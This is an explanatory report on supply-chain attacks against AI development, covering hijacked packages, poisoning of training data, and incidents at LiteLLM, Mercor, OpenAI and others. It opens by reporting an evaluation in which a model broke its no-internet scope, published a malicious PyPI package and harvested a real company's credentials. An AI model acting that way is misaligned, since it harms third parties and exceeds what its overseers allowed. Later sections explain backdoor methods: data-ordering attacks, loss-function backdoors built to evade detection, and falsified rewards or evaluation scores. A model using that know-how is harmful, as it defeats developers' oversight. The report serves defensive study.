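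In a case disclosed in July 2026, the attacker was a language model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the connection open. In the test environment, the model found setup instructions for new developers that named a nonexistent Python package. It registered a PyPI account and published a malicious package under that name.

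The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the package sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically.

There was no genuine package to hijack, so this was not a hijacked release, and it was not an attempt to influence a model. The model that published the package noted in its recorded reasoning that doing so would be a real attack if the internet connection were real, but then wrongly concluded that everything was simulated. This reasoning would have made no difference to another model trained on the package's code.

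A package that was on PyPI for an hour is unlikely to end up in a training corpus. Anthropic said it would publish a lightly redacted transcript of the run, which a web crawler is much more likely to collect than the package.

### Could a hijacker plant poison in a trusted repository?

Instead of attacking computers, someone with a stolen GitHub account could quietly commit code meant to poison a model to a popular repository that corpus builders already collect. That single attack would be both a hijacking and a poisoning, which is the most serious objection to treating hijacked releases and planted poison as separate problems.

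A popular repository gives an attacker some advantages over a new one. Datasets such as CodeSearchNet select popular projects, so the attacker would not need to buy stars. An attacker with the maintainer's account could also make changes without anyone else's approval. The Stack v2 favours popular repositories when choosing between near-duplicate files, so it would be more likely to keep the poisoned copy.

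The repository's name could also help an attacker. Lozhkov and colleagues put the repository name and file paths before the code about half the time when they prepared StarCoder2's training data, so poison in a well-known library would often appear under that library's name. The name might even act as a trigger that makes the model behave differently when a programmer is working on that library. This is a guess, but an attacker could not easily get the same effect from a new repository.

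One repository may not be enough, however. StarCoder2's developers joined all the files from a repository into a single training example, so hundreds of poisoned files from one project would be close together instead of scattered throughout training. Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples when the samples were densely packed, though they saw this only when each batch contained many of them. An attacker would probably do better to poison a few files in each of many repositories, but that would mean stealing many accounts. For a corpus like The Stack v3, which doesn't require stars for original repositories, creating new repositories would be easier.

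A hijacker would also be more likely to get caught. A popular project has contributors who know what its files used to contain, and a false comment or a pointless line might puzzle one of them. The account's owner might notice a commit they did not make. The poison would have to go unnoticed until the next crawl, while a new repository could stay online for years without anyone reading it closely.

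In March 2026, somebody used stolen GitHub accounts to add malware to more than 240 Python repositories, including web applications and machine learning research code. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) traces the campaign to malicious code editor extensions that had stolen the developers' GitHub credentials. Most of the repositories that Sharma names appear to be small, and one of the notable ones had 70 stars.

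The attacker took the latest genuine commit on each repository's main branch, added malware to a file such as main.py or setup.py, and replaced the original with the altered commit. The altered commit kept the original author, message and author date. In one repository, the code appeared to date from April 2017, although the attacker had changed it in March 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the method leaves no visible trail of commits or pull requests on GitHub's website.

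It did leave other traces. Git records both when a commit was first written and when it was last rewritten, and these dates were up to nine years apart. In many of the altered commits, the committer's email address was "null", and one developer discovered the attack after seeing that "null" had committed to most of their repositories. GitHub's public activity records also showed that the clean commit had been replaced. Every infected file used the same odd variable name, so a simple search found hundreds of them.

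The Stack v2's filters would have kept this malware out of the training data. Its main part was an encoded string of about 4,800 characters, identical in every repository, which would have failed both the line-length limit and the encoded-data check. Because those rules remove the whole file, a crawl during the attack would also have lost the victims' genuine code in these files. Earlier that month, the same attacker had used invisible characters to hide code in at least 151 other repositories. A long payload of this kind on one line would also fail the line-length limit, but a short one might pass.

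The aim was to infect computers, and Sharma thinks the attacker was probably after cryptocurrency wallets and stored passwords. But with the same access, the attacker could have put a different readable text in each repository. More than 240 repositories could hold as many documents as Souly and colleagues used, at one or two per repository. Access on that scale is clearly possible, but the changes might not last long enough, since some owners had begun to restore their repositories within a week of the first infections.

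No hijacker is publicly known to have used a stolen account to plant code meant to poison a model, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Security companies found the March attack because its code was obviously malicious and contacted strange servers when it ran. A misleading comment or a harmless line used as a trigger would not look obviously malicious or contact any server.

### Can malware harm a model by accident?

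Malicious code can affect a language model even if the code's author never thought about language models. *StarCoder* (2023) reports removing 654 unsafe files from The Stack before version 1.2 and warns that the model might be able to write malware, a use its licence prohibits.

A model may be able to write malware when asked without adding it to ordinary programs. It would add it only if training made malicious code a likely continuation of ordinary code. Code from unrelated hijackings is poorly suited to teaching this, because the payloads differ between attacks and share no trigger. Copies from the same attack tend to be identical, so deduplication removes most of them. Stray malware would also make up a much smaller share of the training data than insecure code did in the experiments on emergent misalignment.

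Malicious web addresses, like those in the study by Chen and colleagues, are a more plausible source of accidental harm because scammers publish them in readable documentation that a crawler can easily collect. It is still uncertain how many of those addresses the models learned in training.

The attacker's address was encrypted in the AntV payload, so a model could not have learned it from the file, but articles about the attack contain it. Security companies usually put brackets around a dot in such addresses so that nobody opens them by mistake. Microsoft, SafeDep and Snyk all did this, but each also printed the working address at least once, in a code sample, a search query or a list of warning signs. As with published excerpts of malware, the warnings around the address make a model less likely to recommend it.

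Accidental harm should also be easier to detect than a backdoor. If stray malware did make a model write dangerous code, that code could appear in response to ordinary requests, because no trigger would hide it. A developer who routinely scans the model's output would have a reasonable chance of finding it.

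## What can a hijacked package do inside a training pipeline?

A hijacked package can read and change whatever the program that loads it can. In a training pipeline, this may include the training text, the calculations that turn the text into a model, and the finished model's weights. Researchers have used altered training code to implant backdoors in small models. In three real attacks on AI libraries between 2022 and 2026, the malicious code took keys, files or computing power, and analysts reported no altered models.

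### What each stage exposes

| Stage | What a package could read | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Downloaded pages, and the keys to the storage that holds them | Which sources the crawler visits and what it saves |
| Cleaning | The whole corpus as it passes through | The filters' decisions and the documents themselves |
| Data loading | Each batch of text on its way to the model | The content and order of the batches |
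| Training | The weights and the current batch | The measure of error that training tries to reduce, or the weights |
| Saving | The finished weights | The saved file |
| Evaluation | Test questions and the model's answers | The scores |

Changes made early in the pipeline last longest. If malware adds documents to a stored corpus, they become part of the training data for every model later trained on that corpus, even after someone removes the malware. The altered files also remain as evidence that an investigator can compare with an older copy. A change made during data loading or training may exist only in memory, so the model's weights may hold the only trace of it afterwards.

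Python lets any library that a program has loaded replace functions in the others, so even a hijacked progress-bar library could in principle interfere with another library's calculations. But a hijacked package on a machine that crawls the web can't change model weights on a different machine unless the two share storage or the package finds credentials for the second.

Stealing a model's weights is harder to hide than stealing keys. A key is usually less than a kilobyte, while a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an upload of that size may show up in network records. A hijacked package can tamper with a saved model without a large upload, and some model file formats can also contain code that runs when the file is opened.

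Malware at the evaluation stage could hide damage done earlier by reporting normal scores, though only for tests that run on the infected machine.

### Getting in without a crawler

Corpus filters don't examine installed software. If malware adds text after the cleaning stage, deduplication has already run, so even thousands of identical documents would stay in the corpus.

A hijacked package doesn't depend on a crawler's visit, but somebody must install the release before the registry removes it. Many teams set up their software once and reuse it for weeks, so they would probably not install a release that was available for only three hours. Fixed version numbers and isolated machines make an infection even less likely.

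An attacker who gets in has usually never seen the pipeline. Code that steals passwords can look in the same few places on every machine, but code that changes a model has to work with data, settings and a model its author knows little about. Two academic experiments dealt with this problem, and both are at least five years old.

### Changing the order of the training data

Training software normally shuffles its data before dividing it into batches. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that hardly anyone checks whether the shuffle is random. They showed that an attacker who controls the shuffle can damage a model without adding or editing any data. The attack code could sit in the program that picks the samples, the storage system, or the software that fetches batches ahead of time.

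The order matters because each batch changes the model before the next one arrives. Let θ be the weights, η the size of each adjustment, *g*ⱼ the gradient of batch *j* (the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error on that batch) and *H*ⱼ the rate at which that gradient changes as the weights move. After one pass through the data, approximately:

θ(end) = θ(start) − η Σⱼ *g*ⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σₖ₍ₖ﹤ⱼ₎ *H*ⱼ*g*ₖ

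The first sum is the same whatever the order of the batches, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. Random shuffling tends to even out these differences, but the attacker picks an order that doesn't.

The researchers assumed that the attacker could not see the model. Their code therefore trained a separate small model on the same batches, used it to estimate how difficult each example was, and sorted the data by that estimate. They tested four sorting rules on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AG News, a dataset of news articles to classify by topic. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four rules.

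| Test set | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Individual examples reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news model. Reordering individual examples had more, because it also changes which examples share a batch. The last column understates the damage to the image models because it shows each model's best result, which came in the first pass through the data, when the attack code was still only collecting examples. In almost all later passes, the image models did little better than guessing.

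Shumailov and colleagues also implanted a backdoor using only genuine images. Their code selected ordinary images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of poisoned images, and put them into the batch. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 68% of the time when the attacker could not see the model and 91% when they could, compared with 99% for poisoned images. The first two rates varied between runs by 19 and 13 percentage points respectively.

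This attack would probably transfer badly to language model pretraining, because it uses the first pass to learn what the data contains, and language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. It would work better in fine-tuning, which often repeats a small dataset.

### Changing how training measures error

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) altered only the code that calculates the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the running program or the finished model.

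For each batch, the altered code makes a second version in memory that contains the trigger and the attacker's chosen answers. It calculates the loss on both versions and returns a weighted sum:

*loss* = α₀ × *loss on the real task* + α₁ × *loss on the backdoor*

The rest of the training program then runs as usual and teaches the model both tasks by reducing this combined number. Anyone who inspected the stored data would find no poisoned examples, because they exist only for a moment.

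Choosing α₀ and α₁ is difficult. Giving the backdoor too much weight makes the model do badly at its real job, which somebody notices, but with too little weight the model doesn't learn it. The right balance depends on the data and the model, which this attacker can't see, so the code calculates it during training from the gradients of the two tasks. An optional third term trains the model to evade tests for backdoors.

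Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the method on image models, where a single changed pixel could serve as the trigger. They also made a face-counting model secretly identify particular people, and made another model classify every review that mentioned a certain name as positive. The last attack needs no tampering with the input, because the name already appears in reviews.

The extra calculations slow training down, which could give the attack away. Running the malicious part only towards the end of training reduces the delay. Someone reading the source code carefully could also find the attack, but the researchers thought that existing tests would not. The tests in three popular training libraries checked that the loss had the right shape, meaning how its numbers are arranged, but did not check their values. Exact values are hard to test because they vary with the hardware. This was in 2020,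 and the libraries may have better tests now.

### What this means for language models

Neither experiment involved a model that writes text. More recent evidence comes from poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. Both groups put documents directly into the training data, which malware in the data loader could also do, so their results apply more directly to a hijacked package than to files planted on GitHub.

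Malware in the loader would also make it much easier to poison enough documents. It could reach the 0.1% share in Hu and colleagues' main experiments by replacing one document in every thousand.

The package would have to keep poisoning the data throughout the training run, though. If somebody discovered the malware a tenth of the way through, the model would have seen only about a tenth of the poison. Developers of large models also save the weights at intervals during training. Once they knew when the infected release had arrived, they could retrain from a copy saved before then, which would be expensive but should remove the backdoor if the stored data was clean.

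An attacker whose code ran during fine-tuning would need less time, and any backdoor it planted would have fewer later stages to survive. Tran and colleagues implanted their backdoor at this stage, but they controlled the whole process, and that control would be harder to get in someone else's pipeline.

### torchtriton, December 2022

PyTorch is one of the main libraries for building and training neural networks. Its developers publish a test version every night, and in 2022 this version depended on a package called torchtriton, which they distributed from their own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. Python's installer gave PyPI's copy precedence, so people who installed the nightly version on Linux received the malicious package. The attacker had not stolen an account or hijacked an existing package, because the genuine torchtriton was not on PyPI.

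PyTorch says the risk lasted from 25 to 30 December and that it learned of the problem at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. The stable version of the library was unaffected. The malicious program ran only if the user's code imported triton. PyTorch did not import triton by default, so some people who installed the package never ran the program.

When it did run, it collected the machine's environment variables (settings that often include passwords and keys), the user's SSH keys, and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, much as the node-ipc malware did later.

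The program read files but did not change them. It skipped any file of 99,999 bytes or more, which would have excluded nearly all model weights, since even a tiny model with a million parameters takes up about 2 million bytes. It could have copied small files of training data or source code. According to Wiz (2022), the package's creator said they had meant no harm and had deleted everything they collected, which outsiders can't check.

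### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for recognising objects in images. An attacker opened pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and one of the project's automated jobs ran the commands. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker then tampered with a cache that the release job used. The TanStack attacker exploited a shared cache in the same way 17 months later.

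The project's own release process published the first two malicious releases, and provenance attestations helped investigators establish this. The attestations were accurate about where the releases came from, even though the releases were malicious. The attacker uploaded two more releases with an old publishing token that the project had not revoked. These had no attestation and no matching activity in the source repository.

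The times below come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

| Release | Published (UTC) | Available for | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 12 h 24 min | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 1 h | Mined cryptocurrency |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 8 h 27 min | Sent out environment variables and a list of files |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 h 42 min | Mined cryptocurrency on Linux |

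Mining uses a computer's processor to earn digital money for somebody else, and it made the attack easy to notice. Users reported processors running at full capacity, and Google Colab, which rents out computers for machine learning, blocked some of their accounts for suspected mining. The first complaint about a block came less than three hours after the first release.

Release 8.3.45 sent its stolen data to a public web service that logged only the first 100 messages at each address. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found the logs. The first message from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after the release appeared on PyPI, and the log was full 43 seconds later. Each run of the malware sent two messages, so the log covers the first 50 runs. Of these, 44 were in automated GitHub Actions jobs, presumably building or testing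 software. Only six were on machines set up for AI work, four in Amazon's machine learning service SageMaker and two in Colab.

The first two releases put their malicious code in the part of the library that creates a model, so it ran whenever a program loaded one. From there, it could have tampered with the model, but instead it downloaded and started a mining program. Some users worried about the company's model files because scanners on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, had flagged several of them. Schulz and colleagues concluded that these were false alarms and found no sign of a malicious model.

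### PyTorch Lightning, 30 April 2026

PyTorch Lightning handles much of the routine work of training. It passes batches to the model, triggers weight updates and saves copies of the weights, so anyone who hijacks the library can run code at several stages of the pipeline. On 30 April 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of the library's main package, lightning, numbered 2.6.2 and 2.6.3.

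The attacker almost certainly used a stored publishing token, according to Snyk's *lightning PyPI Compromise* (2026). Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, agrees that the uploads bypassed the normal release process, which publishes three related packages within seconds of one another. The attacker published only one, built with a different version of Python. Snyk and Costa disagree about whether the project's repository had a tag for version 2.6.2. Snyk says the maintainers created one in March, before a failed attempt to publish that version. If so, users were already waiting for a release with that number.

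None of this explains how the attacker got the token. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation at its last update on 12 May.

The advisory also doesn't give the times when the releases appeared or when PyPI blocked them, so the length of exposure is uncertain. Costa says PyPI quarantined them "within hours". Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* puts the second release 13 minutes after the first, and Costa puts it about an hour after. A user reported 2.6.3 on GitHub at 13:13 UTC, which shows only that it was available by then. Snyk counted 311,027 downloads of lightning on a normal day, or about 13,000 an hour, though many would be repeat downloads by automated jobs or requests for an older version.

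As in the axios attack, somebody used a project account to close warnings on GitHub. Four reports came in between 13:13 and 14:07, and the account closed each within about 15 minutes.

The advisory may also have directed some users to the wrong package. OSV's entry lists pytorch-lightning, an older, separately available package that Snyk says was unaffected. GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), an entry in another public database, lists lightning.

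The malware started in the background when a program imported the library. It searched files, cloud services and the memory of running programs for keys, and also looked for cryptocurrency data. Although it arrived in a Python library, it contained code to spread through npm packages that the victim could publish, as well as code to commit malicious files to the victim's GitHub repositories. According to Snyk, the npm code was there because the attacker had reused the main program from an earlier npm attack.

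The best evidence that the release did not tamper with models is Costa's comparison of 2.6.3 with the last clean release. Apart from the changes that installed and started the malware, 28 files differed, including some of the library's training code, and Costa attributes all of these differences to three months of ordinary development. But the comparison covers only the published library. Sonatype reports that the malware also tried to download another program from the attacker's server, so an infected machine might have run code that was never in the package.

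Those 28 files would have been a good place to hide an altered loss calculation. The credential stealer was an 11-megabyte JavaScript file in a Python library, and automated scanners found it within about 18 minutes. A few changed lines in a genuine training function would not contact a server or steal passwords, so a scanner that checks for that behaviour would probably miss them.

### Stolen tokens for datasets and models

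Malware can also affect training after it is gone from the machine. A training program often needs a token to download restricted datasets or upload its results, for example to Hugging Face. If the token also allows write access, whoever steals it can alter the dataset or the model from their own computer until somebody revokes the token. Many corpora are in rented cloud storage, and the Lightning malware collected keys to such storage.

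Attackers already use hijacked software packages to infect others. PyPI's (2026) report on the hijacking of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, describes a cycle in which infected packages steal access tokens and attackers use those tokens to infect more packages. A poisoned dataset could spread poison in a similar way, but only if people trained models on it.

An attacker who stole a well-known institution's token could also change its original dataset, rather than having to persuade developers to use an unfamiliar copy. The change would reach anyone who then downloaded the latest version, but not anyone who already had a copy or requested a specific earlier version.

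Such a change might stay online much longer than a hijacked release, because a few hundred altered documents among millions run no code that a scanner could detect. Somebody checking the dataset's version history could find the edit, but would have to tell it apart from an ordinary correction.

Neither Snyk nor Costa reports that anyone used a token stolen through Lightning to alter a dataset or a model. To rule this out, a dataset's owners would have to check every change made since the token was stolen.

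### Packages installed while a model trains

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. For programming tasks, the model often works in an isolated environment, a temporary computer or container where it can edit files and run commands. The task may require the model to install a package, or the environment may install packages each time it starts.

Installing packages each time a training run starts a new environment can greatly increase the chance of getting a hijacked release. If a malicious release is available for three hours, a team that rebuilds its training software once every 30 days, at a random time, has about a 0.4% chance of rebuilding it in that period. A training run that starts new environments every few minutes will certainly start some in that period, and will install the malicious release if it uses the affected package, downloads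 directly from the public registry and accepts the newest version. Developers can avoid this by preparing the environments in advance. Most commercial developers don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to know how many do this.

Malware in such an environment normally can't reach the weights, which are on other machines. It can reach the task, the model's work and any keys left there, and it may also be able to reach the tests that check whether the model has succeeded. If it falsified a test result, the training program would adjust the weights using the wrong reward. For instance, if the malware made every program containing a certain insecure command pass, the model might learn to write that command more often.

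This would be a roundabout way to poison a model. The attacker would have to know how the environment reports its results and produce enough false rewards to outweigh the correct ones. A sudden jump in the success rate might also alert the developer. Causing random failures would require much less knowledge of the system, but it would waste computing time and make the model worse without teaching it anything the attacker had chosen.

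Isolation limits the damage only if it works. An environment with an accidental internet connection, like the one from which Claude Mythos 5 published its PyPI package, could download a hijacked package during training, and the malware could then send out whatever it found.

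## Which AI organisations have hijacked packages reached, and what was taken?

In 2026, hijacked packages reached at least two organisations that help build language models. OpenAI lost a small number of credentials. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories, confirmed a breach, and extortionists claim to have taken about four terabytes of data from it. Attackers also hijacked tools that many other AI developers install. None of these cases includes a confirmed change to training data or a model.

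### Trivy and the LiteLLM releases of March 2026

LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to language models. Some firms run it as a gateway, a server that all their model requests pass through, so the machine it runs on may hold keys for several model providers and cloud services. Socket estimated that LiteLLM is downloaded about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*.

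The attack began with another program, Trivy, which developers use to scan software for known security flaws. TeamPCP, the group later suspected of the TanStack attack, used one of the Trivy project's automated accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4, on 19 March 2026, according to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). The group also tampered with 75 of the 76 version tags on the ready-made GitHub job that runs Trivy, so projects using the tag for an older version could also get the malware.

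LiteLLM's developers scanned their own code with Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates*, by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), describes three weaknesses in LiteLLM's automated build. The build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it used the malicious one. The scan ran in the same environment as every other step, including the one that published releases. That environment also held long-lived publishing tokens, including one for PyPI. The scanner did not need these tokens but could read them, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got them that way.

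On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious releases directly to PyPI, without changing the source repository. The first, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC and carried its malicious code in the gateway's main file. The second, 1.82.8, followed soon after and added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

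A programming mistake exposed the second release. Its startup file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same startup file, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a developer named McMahon traced his computer's freeze to the package. He published his findings on the website of FutureSearch, which was the first to report the attack to PyPI. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that by 13:03 UTC, somebody using the owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub, and hundreds of bots had filled it with spam.

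### How long the March releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the releases were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would be until about 11:20 UTC. A security alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM also says anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 may be affected. Dholakia and Jaff say the company and PyPI had deleted the files by 16:00.

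The sources don't explain the difference, and the longest period is safest for anyone checking old records. LiteLLM published a volunteer's script for this purpose, but by default it searches only up to 12:44. If NHS Digital's time is right, the default search would miss installations in the last 54 minutes before the quarantine.

The scale became clearer only in August. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Another security company, CloudSEK, put the number of potentially exposed organisations at more than 2,500 (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). Finding a company's domain in the archive doesn't prove that anyone broke into that company.

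SOCRadar (2026) reports that, according to the August research, the exposure also began before the 40-minute period on PyPI. This may be because the malicious version of Trivy had already been stealing credentials from build machines for five days.

Many developers could have installed LiteLLM without choosing it. SOCRadar lists MLflow among the tools that could install it as an indirect dependency. Machine learning teams use MLflow to record their training runs, so this is one way the malware could have reached a training pipeline.

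### What Mercor confirmed and what the extortionists claimed

Mercor recruits specialists such as doctors and lawyers to produce data that improves AI models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a security breach and described itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor said it had contained the incident and that outside investigators were investigating. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that a Mercor spokesperson, when asked, did not say whether anyone had accessed customers' or contractors' data.

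Everything more specific comes from other people. The extortion group Lapsus$ said that it had taken as much as four terabytes and published samples, which appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown based on court filings and the hackers' claims:

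| Material | Claimed size |
|---|---|
| Source code of Mercor's platform | 939 GB |
| User database | 211 GB |
| Recorded interviews and identity documents | About 3 TB |

The Next Web also writes that Mercor found the breach had exposed about four terabytes of data, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* says Mercor had not validated the claim. The samples, if genuine, show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not how much.

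It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, because TeamPCP carried out the LiteLLM attack. Nolan cites researchers at Wiz who think the two groups had begun to work together. TeamPCP could have passed on credentials it had stolen from Mercor, but nobody has published evidence of this.

For AI developers, the most worrying possibility is that the thieves learned how laboratories train their models. Nolan says reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects are unconfirmed. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by WIRED, says the exposed material may include the rules laboratories use to select and label data. The claimed breakdown of the stolen data does not list customers' datasets separately, though some could be in the source code or the database.

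The interviews might count as training data too. A lawsuit accuses Mercor of using recorded interviews with job candidates to train AI models, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor strongly disputes the claims in the lawsuits against it.

Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. The Next Web says Meta made no public statement, but the report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre attributes news of the pause to a company spokesman. The same report says Anthropic declined to comment. TechRepublic, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor and investigated whether the breach had exposed its own training data.

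Social Media Today's *Meta pauses all contracts with Mercor after breach* suggests that the attack could have compromised the integrity of Mercor's data, but gives no evidence that anyone altered it. Altering it would have required write access. Such access would have been more serious at Mercor than at most companies, because Mercor produces material for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning, where Wang and colleagues needed only 20 poisoned samples to plant a backdoor.

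### OpenAI after the TanStack attack

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used the TanStack project's own release job to publish malicious releases, which infected two OpenAI employees' devices. Two days later, OpenAI reported in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had accessed some of the internal source code repositories the two employees could use, and had copied a limited amount of credential material from those repositories. OpenAI says the attack affected no other information or code in them.

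The repositories contained code-signing certificates for OpenAI's products. Computers use these certificates to check which company an application comes from, so a thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT application look genuine. OpenAI doesn't say outright whether the thieves copied the certificates. It replaced them as a precaution and gave Mac users until 12 June to update their applications.

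OpenAI then checked for misuse of the old certificates by reviewing past requests for Apple to approve software signed with them, and found nothing unexpected. It also confirmed that its published software contained no unauthorised changes, and reported no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property. Training data and model weights would presumably count as intellectual property, but OpenAI did not mention either in its statement.

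OpenAI had been introducing extra protection against hijacked packages since the axios attack in March, including a setting that makes a computer wait before installing a new release. The two infected devices had not yet received it.

The same wave of attacks produced a malicious release of mistralai, the Python library for using models from the French company Mistral. LiteLLM (2026) explains that the malware ran when a program imported the library. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly, without the library. The release put Mistral's customers at risk, but it is not evidence that anyone reached the systems where Mistral trains its models.

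### The second LiteLLM hijacking, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process to use trusted publishing and signed container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs), according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Only an account tied to one laptop in the company's office could approve a release. Seven months later, an attacker used the new process to publish malware.

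The attack started on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly committed a settings file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to a system for running AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which is based on the company's own analysis, staff soon noticed the error, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

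The attacker used it on 10 October, more than four months later. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions, which gave the attacker full control of all the organisation's repositories. Late that evening, the attacker ran two jobs that collected two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of both runs.

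On the morning of 21 October, the attacker switched off the protection on the release process and made it take source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a copy of the genuine project, BerriAI/litellm. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

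LiteLLM's own release process therefore built, signed and published version 1.107.0. It appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, and the container images followed seven minutes later. A researcher at Upwind reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the release at 13:23, 104 minutes after it appeared, but the malicious images remained available until 14:20. The source code tagged as version 1.107.0 in the official repository contained no malware.

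Early reports gave a different explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. Help Net Security, for example, reported that LiteLLM initially believed the attacker had found them in the logs of an internal server. LiteLLM has since said that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and it treats its later analysis as correct.

Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads of the malicious release, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). As with the second release in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It looked for the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, and tried to copy the model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database. Another part of the malware repeatedly checked a file on GitHub for an address to download more code from. Socket found that file empty on the day of the attack, but the attacker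 could have added an address later.

Wiz also saw the attacker use stolen credentials. About four and a half hours after the malware sent them out, the attacker began testing whether keys for Amazon's cloud gave access to language models there. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models at somebody else's expense. This would cost the victims money but would not change the models, because permission to send requests to a model does not include permission to change its weights.

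### Microsoft's agent-framework, November 2026

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python library for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) combines findings from StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. The attacker uploaded the second release, 1.26.2, after PyPI had quarantined the first, 1.26.1, so the quarantine had evidently not removed the attacker's publishing access. None of the three companies could explain how the attacker had obtained that access.

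The library worked normally in both releases because they still relied on Microsoft's genuine core package. A startup file ran the malware in the background, as in the LiteLLM attacks. In the second release, the attacker restored one of Microsoft's original files and named the startup file to look like a diagnostic tool, which made the change harder to spot.

The malware searched the settings of up to 300 running programs and copied saved logins for several services, including Hugging Face, where a stolen token may allow changes to datasets and models. It also requested new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity found no confirmation that it received any. OX Security counted 192,534 downloads of the package a month, or about 270 an hour. The three companies did not identify any organisation that lost credentials.

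### Theft, exposure and alteration

The table sorts the cases by what the published accounts establish. "None reported" applies only to those accounts.

| Case | Credentials stolen | Training data or methods exposed | Training data altered | Model altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March and October | Yes: publishing tokens, then GitHub tokens | None reported | None reported | None reported |
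| Organisations that installed LiteLLM in March | Yes, probably at many of them | Possibly at Mercor | None reported | None reported |
| Mercor | Likely, but Mercor gave no details | Claimed, not confirmed | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI, May | Yes, a limited amount | OpenAI found no evidence | None reported | None reported |
| Organisations that installed LiteLLM in October | Yes, and the attacker tested some within hours | None reported | None reported | None reported |
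| Organisations that installed agent-framework | Attempted, no victim named | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The PyTorch Lightning malware reached further into training software than any of these, but it also stole keys and had no reported effect on a model.

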